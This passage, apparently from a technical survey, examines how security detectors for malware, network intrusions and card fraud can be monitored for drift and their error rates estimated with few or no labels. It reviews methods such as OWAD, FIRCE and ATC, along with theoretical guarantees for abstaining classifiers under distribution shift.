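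On four collections of spam, phishing pages and network attacks, MD3 raised six alarms, two of them false because accuracy had not fallen much. A monitor that tracked the feature distributions raised twelve, seven of them false. MD3 needed labels for 5% to 19% of each stream, and its accuracy was within 3.3 percentage points of a monitor that had every label. However, it was less sensitive on the phishing pages, where it found one drift and the fully labelled monitor found two.

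Monitoring the share of uncertain events has a larger weakness, which Sethi and Kantardzic showed with an artificial example. They shifted all the features at once and the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of uncertain events changed by at most 5 points because the events had landed far from the decision boundary, on the wrong side. The feature monitor did detect the change. They consider such shifts rare in practice, but an attacker who disguises malware as typical benign software would have a similar effect.

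### When normal behaviour changes

Detectors trained only on normal activity are especially sensitive to changes in that activity, because they treat anything unfamiliar as an attack. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a monitor designed for these detectors. OWAD replaces each of the detector's outputs with its rank among the outputs for known normal events, since the raw outputs often fall within a narrow range. It then compares histograms of old and new ranks with a permutation test. In tests on network traffic and supercomputer logs, this method detected the shift in both, but the same test on the raw outputs missed both.

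Han and colleagues also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on logs from a Chinese power grid. The table shows the number of false positives on three devices.

| | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 | Week 18, if updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 14 | 25 | 79 | not updated |
| Device B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| Device C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD reported shifts on devices B and C, with p-values below 0.001. Both had harmless causes. On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service had changed dramatically. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. OWAD also selected which log entries to label before updating the detector. For one device, it selected about 200 entries, which an operator labeled in half an hour.

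The updates were clearly useful, but analysts would have noticed a rise from 45 to 1,027 false positives even without a monitor. The change on device A was subtler. False positives there rose more than fivefold, but OWAD reported no shift (p = 0.257). The trial had no reliable record of which real attacks occurred, so it provides no evidence about attacks the detector missed.

A new batch of traffic may contain attacks as well as new normal behaviour. *Mateen* (Alotaibi and Maffeis, 2024) therefore compares reconstruction errors using a test that gives less weight to extreme values, which are more likely to come from attacks. This helps the monitor recognise changes in benign traffic but also makes it less likely to report a new attack. With labels for only 1% of incoming events, the system improved F1 by 4% on a dataset with slight changes and by 73% on one with heavy changes.

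### Conformal signals in network traffic

*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates a conformal p-value for each of an intrusion detector's predictions and processes the traffic in chunks. If the share of low p-values in a chunk exceeds a threshold, the system retrains the detector on recent traffic. *FADES* (2026), an extension by the same group, sets the threshold at about the share expected when nothing has changed. Taken literally, that is too low, because if 5% of p-values should be low, 38% of unchanged chunks of 100 flows would exceed 5% by chance. In practice, fewer than 2% of chunks triggered retraining, so either the threshold must have been higher than stated or the p-values must have been higher than the theory assumes.

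The group's proposed variant trains one model, divides the training data into parts, scores each part with that model and pools the scores as the reference set. The division can't matter when the same model scores every part, although *FADES* credits it for the variant's good results. The conformal guarantee also does not apply, because the model has trained on all the examples it scores for the reference set. The variant still performed about as well as one that trains a separate model for each part, and it was up to 64% faster.

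Chunk size had a large effect on running time. Barrett and colleagues trained a detector on UNSW-NB15 and ran it on traffic from a laboratory network of ten household devices. When they checked for changes after every flow, the system recalibrated 3,133 times and took 57 hours. They then let the system shorten its chunks when alarms were frequent and lengthen them when alarms were rare. With this change, it recalibrated seven times and finished in half an hour, and F1 rose slightly, from 0.982 to 0.986.

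Even those seven were probably unnecessary. The simplest conformal variant never triggered retraining in this set-up and had an F1 of 0.993. When the training data came from the household network itself, the variant again never triggered retraining and had an F1 of 0.9999. The new traffic evidently did little harm to the detector's performance, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether alarms occur when a detector needs retraining.

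*FADES* also examines whether only attacks set off the alarm. The system retrained after 1.59% of chunks that contained attacks and 2.30% of chunks that did not. The monitor therefore responds to more than attacks, and an operator could not treat an alarm as a sign of one. The paper doesn't compare the alarms with drops in accuracy.

The group also tried CADE's distance score as the monitor, retraining its autoencoder after every alarm. None of the three versions they tried, including a much smaller one, finished a run in seven days, while the conformal version took 13 minutes. CADE's running time depends on how often it has to retrain. In Han and colleagues' comparison, CADE took 975 seconds to process 100,000 events and adapt to them once, while OWAD took 116. CADE's time would be acceptable if it only had to adapt every few weeks.

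### Retraining only after an alarm

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested whether alarms can reduce retraining. They trained classifiers to tell apart five families of malicious Android apps, using 23,190 apps and no benign ones. They sorted each family by date into batches of 50 and raised an alarm when a batch differed from earlier ones. One monitor used MMD, another tracked the share of outliers in each batch, and a third tracked how neatly successive batches fell into clusters. The table shows the results for a small neural network.

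| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | 100% |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | 69% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| After an outlier alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| Every batch | 96.7% | 0% |

Retraining in response to alarms preserved most of the benefit of constant retraining with less than half the work. However, the researchers tuned the classifiers on the test apps, which they say gives an upper bound on performance, and chose the monitor settings that gave the best results on those same apps. They also did not test retraining on every third batch regardless of alarms, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the timing of retraining and how much from its frequency.

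### Delay, false alarms and cost

The studies measured different things, so the comparison is incomplete.

| Study | Detection delay | False alarms | Cost of responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and Kantardzic (MD3) | Mostly close to a fully labelled monitor on artificial drift | 2 of 6 alarms | Labels for 5% to 19% of the stream |
| Han and colleagues (OWAD) | Up to nine weeks between tests in the power grid | None in two tests on unchanged data | About 200 labels for one device |
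| Barrett and colleagues (FIRCE) | Left to future work | Not separated from useful alarms | 2 to 7 recalibrations with adaptive chunks |
| Berruz Chungata and colleagues | At least one batch, which spans one to three months on average | Not separated from useful alarms | 31% to 42% of the retraining needed for every batch |

The costs also exclude most of the labelling. FIRCE and the malware study assume that correct labels are available when the system retrains, although malware labels can take months to settle. Frequent false alarms also create a security risk. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that an attacker could trigger an overly sensitive monitor to make the defender waste money on labels or to influence what the detector learns.

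### Which failures a monitor can report

A stream monitor is suited to detecting changes that affect a large share of events, such as a software update that alters normal traffic or a broken sensor that fills a feature with zeros. Many of these changes cause false positives, so the monitor mainly helps operators find the cause sooner.

An input monitor is unlikely to detect a rare attack unless the attack looks very unusual and appears in the range the monitor covers. It cannot detect a change in what the inputs mean if the inputs stay the same, as in Solozobov's experiment with payment transactions. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the detector's recall has not fallen. An alarm is also ambiguous, because determining whether a change has made the detector less accurate requires some labels or further assumptions.

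## Estimating the current error rate with few labels or none

To estimate a detector's current error rate, an operator has to check some events, wait for labels to arrive, or infer the rate from the detector's outputs. A monitor's alarm does not measure that rate, and the error rate measured before deployment is a poor substitute. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), a detector caught 92% of malware at a 1% false positive rate when trained on labels that included later discoveries, but only 76% when trained on labels that existed at the time. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a network detector whose F1 of about 0.97 on benchmark records did not carry over to laboratory traffic.

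### Checking a sample by hand

Alerts are the easiest events to audit. In the running example, with 1,090 alerts a day, checking 200 random alerts would estimate precision to within about 4 percentage points, but it would not measure how many threats the detector misses.

Recall calculated from these checks and victims' reports is too high because it leaves out missed attacks that nobody reports. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes this problem for card payments. Investigators check a limited number of alerts, and the bank learns about other fraud only if a customer reports it. Customers who rarely read their statements may not do so. If victims reported four of the ten missed attacks in the running example, measured recall would be 90/94, or 96%, instead of the true 90%.

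An unbiased audit has to include random events that the detector passed. If a share p of them are attacks, the chance that n checks find none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np = 3. An operator who checks n events and finds no attack can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is at most 3/n.

After 3,000 checks that find no attack, the limit is 0.1% of events, or about 1,000 missed attacks a day. That is ten times the base rate, so the audit could not rule out that the detector misses far more attacks than the operator thought existed. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the base rate, or about ten missed attacks a day, takes 300,000 checks. At 80 reviews a day, an estimate that *TESSERACT* (2018) also uses for labelling effort, those checks would take more than ten years.

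Even 300,000 checks would probably not confirm that recall is 90%. If the detector misses ten attacks a day, the sample would contain about three of them on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. Finding three would raise the upper limit to about 26 missed attacks a day, so the operator could claim only that recall is at least 78%.

These calculations assume that the person checking an event can tell whether it is an attack. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections, so someone who relied on them would label many new attacks benign. The definition of an attack can matter even more. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) scored the same saved alerts against two published sets of labels, and precision was 0.944 with one and below 0.001 with the other. The alerts came from MAGIC, an intrusion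 detector that analyses records of activity on a computer.

### Checking the most suspicious events first

Operators can find missed attacks faster by checking high-scoring events more often. Suppose that eight of the ten missed attacks are among the 10,000 highest-scoring events that the detector passed. Checking a random 3,000 of those events would find 2.4 attacks on average, while checking a random 3,000 of all passed events would find 0.03.

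The operator then has to correct for the uneven sampling:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance of checking that event), over all attacks found

Each attack found in the high-scoring group had a 30% chance of selection, so it counts as about 3.3 attacks. On average, the estimate for that group is eight, which matches the true number.

The other two attacks are among about 989,000 events with lower scores. If the operator checks 1,000 of those events, about one audit in 500 will find one of the two attacks, and that attack will count as 989. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every audit misses both attacks. When 1,000 checks find no attack, the 95% upper limit for the low-scoring group is almost 3,000 missed attacks.

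Sampling by score therefore works well for attacks that narrowly escape detection, but it saves almost no labeling effort for attacks disguised as ordinary traffic, because they get the same low scores as the benign events around them. If the operator never checks low-scoring events, the audit can't detect such attacks.

An operator could instead run a collection of known malware through the detector and count how many samples it catches. This needs far fewer checks, but it measures recall on that collection, which may differ from what attackers are sending now. The detector may also have learned those files already. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) cites evidence that large antivirus vendors can see new malware more than 100 days before it appears in VirusTotal's feed.

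### Tracking errors as labels arrive

When labels arrive gradually, an operator could recalculate the error rate after each one, but repeated testing produces false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a procedure that avoids this:

1. Choose a measure of error, such as the share of wrong verdicts, and the largest acceptable increase, such as 5 percentage points.
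2. Use labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper confidence limit for the original error rate.
3. After each new label, update a lower confidence limit for the average error rate since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the acceptable increase.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the operator checks it, for the same reason the betting monitors described earlier do. If the average error rate never rises by more than the acceptable amount, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee holds under any kind of shift, including continuous drift, but requires independent events and an error measure with a fixed maximum.

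Because the test uses the average since deployment, a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the alarm level is 10%, and the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 labels, then jumps to 20%. The average does not reach 10% until another 5,000 labels arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, so that some tests use only recent data. This method can raise false alarms in the long run, but it guarantees a minimum average time before one occurs.

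They tested the procedure on simulated data and two image collections, none related to security. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the acceptable increase was 10 percentage points. Shifting the digits sideways consistently set off the alarm, although people would hardly notice the change, while other distortions that looked worse did less harm.

A threat detector would need a different error measure from the digit reader. In the running example, the detector misclassifies 0.101% of events, and missing every attack would raise that to only 0.11%. An operator could instead track the miss rate among confirmed attacks, but most attacks get confirmed because the detector flagged them, so missed attacks would be undercounted. The guarantee applies to the events that receive labels, so it does not remove this bias. The alarm also cannot come before the labels do.

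### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods need no labels from the current period. The simplest, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the detector's mean confidence in its current verdicts. If the mean is 0.93, the estimated error rate is 7%. The estimate is correct if the detector is still calibrated on average. Earlier experiments showed that it often isn't when attacks change.

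*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which also uses labelled data from before deployment. Suppose the detector made 50 mistakes on 1,000 labelled events. ATC finds a threshold, say 0.7, such that the detector's confidence was below it on exactly 50 of those events. If confidence is below 0.7 on 120 of 1,000 current events, the estimated error rate is 12%.

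ATC assumes only that the number of events below the threshold keeps matching the number of errors, so the 120 events need not be the ones the detector got wrong. The assumption can hold even if the confidences are badly calibrated, but it fails if the detector starts making more mistakes with high confidence.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on images and text. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The third method trains two models separately and uses the share of events on which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

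| Data and change | Average confidence | ATC | Disagreement of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 | 29.6 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row. However, all the methods did much worse on new subgroups, where the classes stay the same but include kinds of object absent from training. Of these tests, this is the most similar to encountering a new malware family. Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift (see the next section).

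*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement between two models misses the mistakes they share, a weakness ensembles also have. It also shows that average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift.

One method estimates a detector's error rate by measuring how much probability would have to move between classes for the detector's outputs to match the class shares in the training data. In its developers' tests on radar recordings, it gave better estimates than the alternatives. But a real increase in attacks would also move a threat detector's outputs away from the training shares, and the method would count that as a loss of accuracy.

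### Estimating missed attacks

Accuracy is the wrong thing to estimate when attacks are rare. ATC's smallest average estimation error in the table, 0.8 percentage points, is about eight times the total error rate in the running example.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called MOVAL. It uses labelled data to recalibrate the model's probabilities separately for each class, then uses the adjusted probabilities to estimate recall, precision and F1 as well as accuracy. On image classification tasks, it reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. The tests used ordinary and medical images, and mainly covered changes in how the images were taken.

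With calibrated attack probabilities, the basic calculation is

estimated recall = sum of probabilities for flagged events / sum of probabilities for all events

In the running example, the probabilities should add up to 90 for the flagged events and 10 for the rest, giving a recall of 90%. The 10 is spread over 998,910 events, so their average probability has to be about 0.00001. If the detector overestimates these probabilities by 0.0001 on average, their sum rises from 10 to 110 and estimated recall falls to 45%.

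The opposite error, overestimating recall, is more dangerous. Suppose 100 disguised attacks a day join the traffic, as in the first section's example of silent failure, and the detector gives each a probability of 0.00001. These probabilities add only 0.001 to the second sum, so the estimate stays at 90% while true recall falls to about 45%.

### Training a second model to predict errors

A second model can learn from labelled data which verdicts tend to be wrong. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter that does this with 12 signals calculated from the first model's outputs, such as its highest probability and its entropy. A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability that each verdict is correct.

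The filter averages these probabilities over a labelled test set and over the current unlabelled data, then tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It returns "suitable" only if the data provide strong evidence against such a fall. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", including when there is too little data to tell.

The result is reliable only if the predicted probabilities of being correct are accurate, on average, on both sets of data. Pouget and colleagues suggest checking this from time to time with a small labelled sample and adjusting the margin:

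new margin = old margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on current data

If the second model overestimates accuracy by 1 percentage point on the test data and by 4 on the current sample, a margin of 5 points shrinks to 2. A small audit is a good way to check for this, although the sample has to be representative and, as the earlier arithmetic shows, a small sample rarely contains a missed attack.

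The researchers tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and images of cells, without adjusting the margin. In nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images, it never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. They state that the filter addresses only changes in the inputs, measures average accuracy, and assumes that nobody manipulates the data, but attackers supply some of a threat detector's data. If a detector produces only one score, all 12 signals depend on it, so the second model can't separate a disguised attack from a benign event with the same score.

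*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels in Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure with predictions from a second model, which is trained to estimate the size of the first model's error from an event's features. Because these predictions are imprecise, the method tracks the share of current events whose predicted error is above a threshold, rather than the average predicted error. It uses labelled data to find a threshold above which most events really do have large errors.

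Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled events exceed the threshold, and 20 of those are false warnings. If 200 of 1,000 current events exceed it, the method subtracts the same 20 and estimates that about 180 have large errors, before allowing for chance. The limit on false alarms assumes that false warnings do not become more common. New but harmless software could break that assumption if the second model wrongly predicts that it will cause errors.

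In tests on housing, bicycle-hire, credit and health data, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly in place of the true ones detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On census data from different American states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% of alarms false. Its guarantee allows this many misses because it limits only false alarms.

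The tests on housing and similar data also gave the second model an advantage. The researchers removed certain groups from the first model's training data, but the second model could still learn about them from its own labelled examples. A security team could not train a second model this way for attacks that do not exist yet, because it has no labelled examples of them.

### When fraud changes but the estimate does not

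Solozobov's experiment with payment transactions, described in the first section, shows that a label-free estimate can fail completely. He divided the data into a reference month and five later months, and relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent transactions in the later months as legitimate. The share labelled fraudulent fell to 0.2% in the last month, while the features stayed the same.

| Last month | Label-free reliability estimate | True F1 |
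|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.641 | 0.142 |
| Altered labels | 0.641 | 0.008 |

The estimate combined changes in the scores with the model's uncertainty, neither of which depends on the labels. Average confidence and ATC would not have changed either.

Solozobov presents the experiment as a simulation of fraudsters evading detection, but relabelling fraud as legitimate turns correct alerts into false positives and creates no missed fraud. Relabelling legitimate transactions as fraud would have simulated evasion better, and the estimate would have been just as steady. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often real fraud changes without affecting the features.

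### Few tests on malware or intrusions

None of the experiments with ATC, MOVAL, the suitability filter or the two tracking procedures used data on malware or network attacks, and published tests of these estimators on such data are scarce. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose not to use drift detectors that rely on measured performance because of their limitations for malware, and monitored the data instead. A closer example is PRODEM, which Solozobov describes as a model that predicts when a card-fraud detector is getting worse. It works month by month on private Mastercard data, so other researchers can't check it on the same transactions.

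Recent work on unlabelled security data mostly tries to update the detector without measuring its error rate. *LFreeDA* (2025) retrains Windows malware detectors on their own most reliable predictions and reports results that match those of methods using up to 300 labelled files. *ADAPT* also learns from predicted labels. Outside security, *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) uses a wireless model's confident predictions to decide when the model needs retraining. If a detector confidently passes an attack, such methods may treat the attack as a benign example.

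Herzog and colleagues came closest to testing ATC's assumption on malware, by applying thresholds from earlier months to new Android apps. If ATC's threshold shifted as far as the CADE-based classifier's did, ATC would overestimate the number of errors about elevenfold. The comparison is imperfect because they retrained their detectors every month, while ATC assumes a fixed model.

An operator can test an estimator more directly by applying it to stored events from a year ago, whose labels have mostly settled, and comparing its estimates with the errors discovered since. Attacks that nobody ever noticed would still count as correct verdicts, so the comparison would be more reliable for false positives than for misses.

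## What can be guaranteed and what cannot be known

Without labels, no estimate of a detector's performance can be right under every shift in the data, because the same unlabelled data can occur both when the detector works well and when it misses nearly every attack. Theorists have therefore looked for weaker guarantees. A detector that may abstain on single events or reject a whole batch can limit its errors even when the inputs change drastically, provided that one rule still labels both the old and the new events correctly.

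### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose 2% of current traffic has features unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because it uses a new protocol. In the running example, that is 20,000 events a day, and the detector passes them all. On the remaining traffic it performs as before, catching 90 attacks, missing 10 and raising about 1,000 false positives.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
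| Labelled training data | the same | the same |
| Unlabelled new data | the same | the same |
| The 20,000 unfamiliar events | all benign | all attacks |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 20,010 |
| Recall | 90% | 0.4% |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 2.1% |

A label-free method uses only the labelled old data, the unlabelled new data and perhaps random numbers. These are the same in both worlds, so the method must report the same error rate in both. If it reports 0.1%, it is right in world A and two percentage points too low in world B. The best compromise is to report 1.1%, which is off by one percentage point in each world.

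The estimate of missed attacks is much worse. The data can't rule out any number of missed attacks in that region, from zero to all 20,000 events. Flagging the whole region would catch every attack in world B, but would add 20,000 false positives a day in world A.

Collecting more unlabelled traffic would measure the 2% more precisely, but *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* points out that it would not show which world is real. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine a detector's current accuracy only if they also determine how the new inputs should be labelled. Every label-free estimator therefore depends on an assumption about the shift.

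Two common assumptions can give different answers even when no input is unfamiliar. Suppose that half of the old files are malicious, that 90% of malicious files and 30% of benign files are packed, and that a detector flags every packed file. Its error rate on the old files is 20%. The share of packed files then falls from 60% to 36%.

- If packed and unpacked files are each as likely to be malicious as before, the error rate is now 17%.
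- If only the base rate has changed, malicious files now make up 10% of the total, and the error rate is 28%.

Both explanations fit the unlabelled files perfectly. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example in which no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which of two features a classifier should use.

### Abstaining on single events

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first general guarantee for classifiers facing arbitrary new inputs. Their learner receives n labelled training events and n unlabelled new events. It produces a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will decide. With high probability, two limits hold:

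- The classifier accepts and misclassifies at most a share 2ε of new events.
- It abstains on at most a share ε of events like those in training.

The first limit applies to errors as a share of all new events, including those on which the classifier abstains. If 2ε is 5% and the classifier abstains on 90% of new events, half of its decisions could be wrong.

The guarantee assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class, such as all linear detectors, and labels both old and new events. The procedure, Rejectron, then works as follows:

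1. Train a classifier on the labelled events.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with the classifier on every training event but disagrees with it on many of the new events it still accepts. "Many" means more than a share ε of all the new events.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and return to step 2 until no such rival exists.

The correct rule agrees with the classifier on every training event, because the classifier makes no errors there. If the classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the new events, the correct rule would be a rival, and the search would not have stopped. Abstentions on familiar events stay rare because every rival agrees with the classifier on the training data.

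In the two-worlds example, one rule that fits the training data might label the unfamiliar events benign while another labels them attacks. Rejectron would detect this disagreement and abstain on all 20,000 events. It would then make no errors on them in either world, but abstaining would not reveal which world was real.

The detector must be able to abstain because its training data may contain no information about some inputs. It needs the unlabelled new data because an attacker who finds a single mistake can repeat it. Each copy may look ordinary, so the detector can tell that there are suspiciously many only by examining the whole batch.

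Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then filled half of a test set with thousands of nearly identical copies of misclassified examples. SelectiveNet, a neural network that can abstain but learns when to do so without using the new inputs, misclassified the copies, though its error rate was only 0.81% when the unfamiliar half consisted of capital letters instead. A simple version of their method, which trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, handled both cases well.

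How much the classifier may abstain depends on how far the inputs have moved:

abstention on new events ≤ abstention on familiar events + total variation distance

This is the distance from the earlier theorem about nonconformity scores, applied to the old and new inputs instead. If 2% of the traffic is new and the rest has not changed, the distance is 0.02, so the classifier could send analysts at least 20,000 events a day. If the old and new inputs do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the classifier may abstain on everything.

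### How much data the guarantee needs

The share ε in the guarantee is

ε = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of events that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. For linear detectors with 99 features, d is 100. With a million labelled events and δ = 1%, ε is 10.8%, so the classifier could still misclassify 21.6% of new events.

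Reducing ε to 0.1% would take about 20 billion labelled events and as many unlabelled ones. Even then, the limit on errors would be 0.2% of events, which is 20 times the base rate in the running example, so a detector could miss every attack and still be within the limit.

These are worst-case limits, so a classifier may do much better on real traffic. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, errors and abstentions together must be at least proportional to √(d/n). The guarantee is weaker when no rule classifies every event correctly. If the best rule may misclassify 0.1% of both old and new events, no method can guarantee that errors on new events and abstentions on old ones both stay below about 1.1%.

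Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtain a better result by giving each abstention a fixed cost c, as in Chow's rule. Their method considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses abstentions to minimise the highest cost that any of those rules could imply. If a mistake costs 1, then

average cost per event ≤ c × total variation distance + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

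With c = 0.1, a distance of 2% and the same d and n as before, the limit is 0.002 + 0.0043 = 0.0063. The first term is the loss from abstaining on exactly the unfamiliar 2%, so not knowing in advance where the shift occurred adds very little. The second term is the usual error from learning with limited data. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The second term is still 43 times the base rate, so this bound cannot guarantee good recall on rare attacks either.

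Both methods also require a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. For many simple classes of rules, no known program can do this efficiently in every case. Developers can use ordinary training instead, but they then lose the theoretical guarantee.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject an entire batch instead. The learner receives the same two kinds of data and must either reject or accept and supply a classifier. If some rule in the class labels all old and new events correctly, the learner has to meet two conditions:

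- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier's error rate on the new data is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An acceptance provides more information than the absence of an alarm from an ordinary monitor, because it comes with a limit on the error rate. But the learner may reject every batch that differs from the training data, even if the difference is harmless.

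Soundness limits the chance that the learner accepts a batch and has a high error rate on it, but not the share of accepted batches with high error rates. If this limit, δ, is 1% and the learner accepts only 2% of batches after some shift, up to half of the accepted batches could have high error rates.

One of the tests checks whether each feature, and each product of several features, has the same average in the old and new data. With 100 features and products of up to four, it compares about 4.6 million averages. The test works for rules that always lie between two polynomials whose average squared gap on the old data is small. If all the relevant averages match, the gap is also small on the new data, and a polynomial fitted to the old labels remains accurate.

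This approach does not work efficiently for every class. Klivans and colleagues prove that for monotone rules, where adding a feature never switches the output from "attack" to "benign", the number of events needed grows exponentially with the number of features. At the rate in their theorem, 1,000 yes-or-no features would require about a trillion events.

### The error that no test can observe

If no rule is perfect on both old and new data, the guarantees depend on a quantity called the joint error:

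λ = the smallest value of (error on old data + error on new data) that any rule in the class achieves

Suppose 1% of events share a certain combination of features, and events with that combination used to be benign but are now all attacks. Nothing else has changed. Any rule gives that combination the same label in both periods, so it is wrong about 1% of events in one period or the other. If some rule in the class is right about everything else, λ is 1%.

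The inputs have not changed, so completeness requires the learner to accept. A classifier that learned the old labels would then let through 10,000 attacks a day in a stream of a million events.

Klivans and colleagues use an extreme version of this example to prove that the limit on a learner's error must grow in proportion to the joint error, λ. They compare a case where the old and new data are identical with one where the inputs are identical but every new label is reversed. A learner that accepts the new data in the first case must be equally likely to accept it in the second, where an accurate classifier becomes almost always wrong. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but a much smaller reversal has the same effect on the events whose labels change. For their general test based on feature averages, the error limit is 32λ + ε, so with a joint error of 1%, the error rate could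 exceed 32%.

A standard inequality separates what an operator can measure from what remains unknown:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest increase, across all rules in the classifier's class, in how often the classifier and a rule disagree on new inputs compared with old ones. The operator can estimate the first and last terms, although calculating the discrepancy can be very slow. But λ depends on the labels of the new inputs, so it "cannot generally be estimated without test labels" (Stavropoulos, 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*).

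Improving the measurable terms can increase λ. Stavropoulos points out that reweighting the training data to resemble the new inputs may reduce the discrepancy while raising λ by an arbitrary amount. He leaves the data unweighted and changes the training objective instead, which removes the first term from the inequality apart from a small error. If nothing has changed and the best rule errs on 1% of events, λ is 2%. The older guarantee then allows an error rate of about 3%, and the new one allows about 2%. Neither guarantee gives a numerical limit unless someone assumes a value for λ.

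### Which detectors the efficient methods cover

The batch tests could reject data because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that accepts shifts of up to roughly ε in total variation distance. It also presents the first efficient methods for abstaining on single events when the training inputs have a known, regular distribution. These methods repeatedly find regions that contain almost only unfamiliar inputs and abstain there.

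*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends batch testing to neural networks that predict numbers. The method requires no assumptions about the new inputs, but it does require a limit on how extreme the new labels can be. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster way to abstain on single events for rules such as "flag the event if A and B are present, or if C and D are present".

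In the table, m is the number of features, and s is the size of the tree or rule. O and Õ leave out constants and smaller factors. "Uniform" means that every combination of yes-or-no features is equally common in training.

| Study | May reject | Detector | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues | Whole batch | Linear, with a perfect rule | Gaussian | m^O(log(1/ε)) |
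| Klivans and colleagues | Whole batch | Linear, without a perfect rule | Gaussian or uniform | m^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Goel and colleagues | Single events | Linear, without a perfect rule | Gaussian or uniform | m^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Goel and colleagues | Single events | Decision tree | Uniform | m^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025 | Whole batch | Sigmoid network with one hidden layer | Bounded, without heavy tails | Polynomial in m, 1/ε and the label range |
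| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026 | Single events | "Or" of several "and" conditions | Uniform | m^O(log² s), for a fixed error level |

"Efficient" here describes how the running time grows with the number of features, so an efficient algorithm can still take impossibly long. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, m^(1/ε²) is 10^200 before counting the hidden constants. If a perfect linear rule exists, the figure is only about 40,000. Stavropoulos shows that under his stricter definition, a broad family of algorithms needs at least m^Ω(1/ε) for imperfect linear rules, where Ω marks a lower limit up to a constant.

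The 2026 method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues also shows how abstaining less can permit more errors. They split λ into the parts that come from old and new data, and let η be the share of familiar events on which the classifier may abstain. The share of new events that it accepts and misclassifies is then at most

new part of λ + (old part of λ + lowest possible training error) / η + ε

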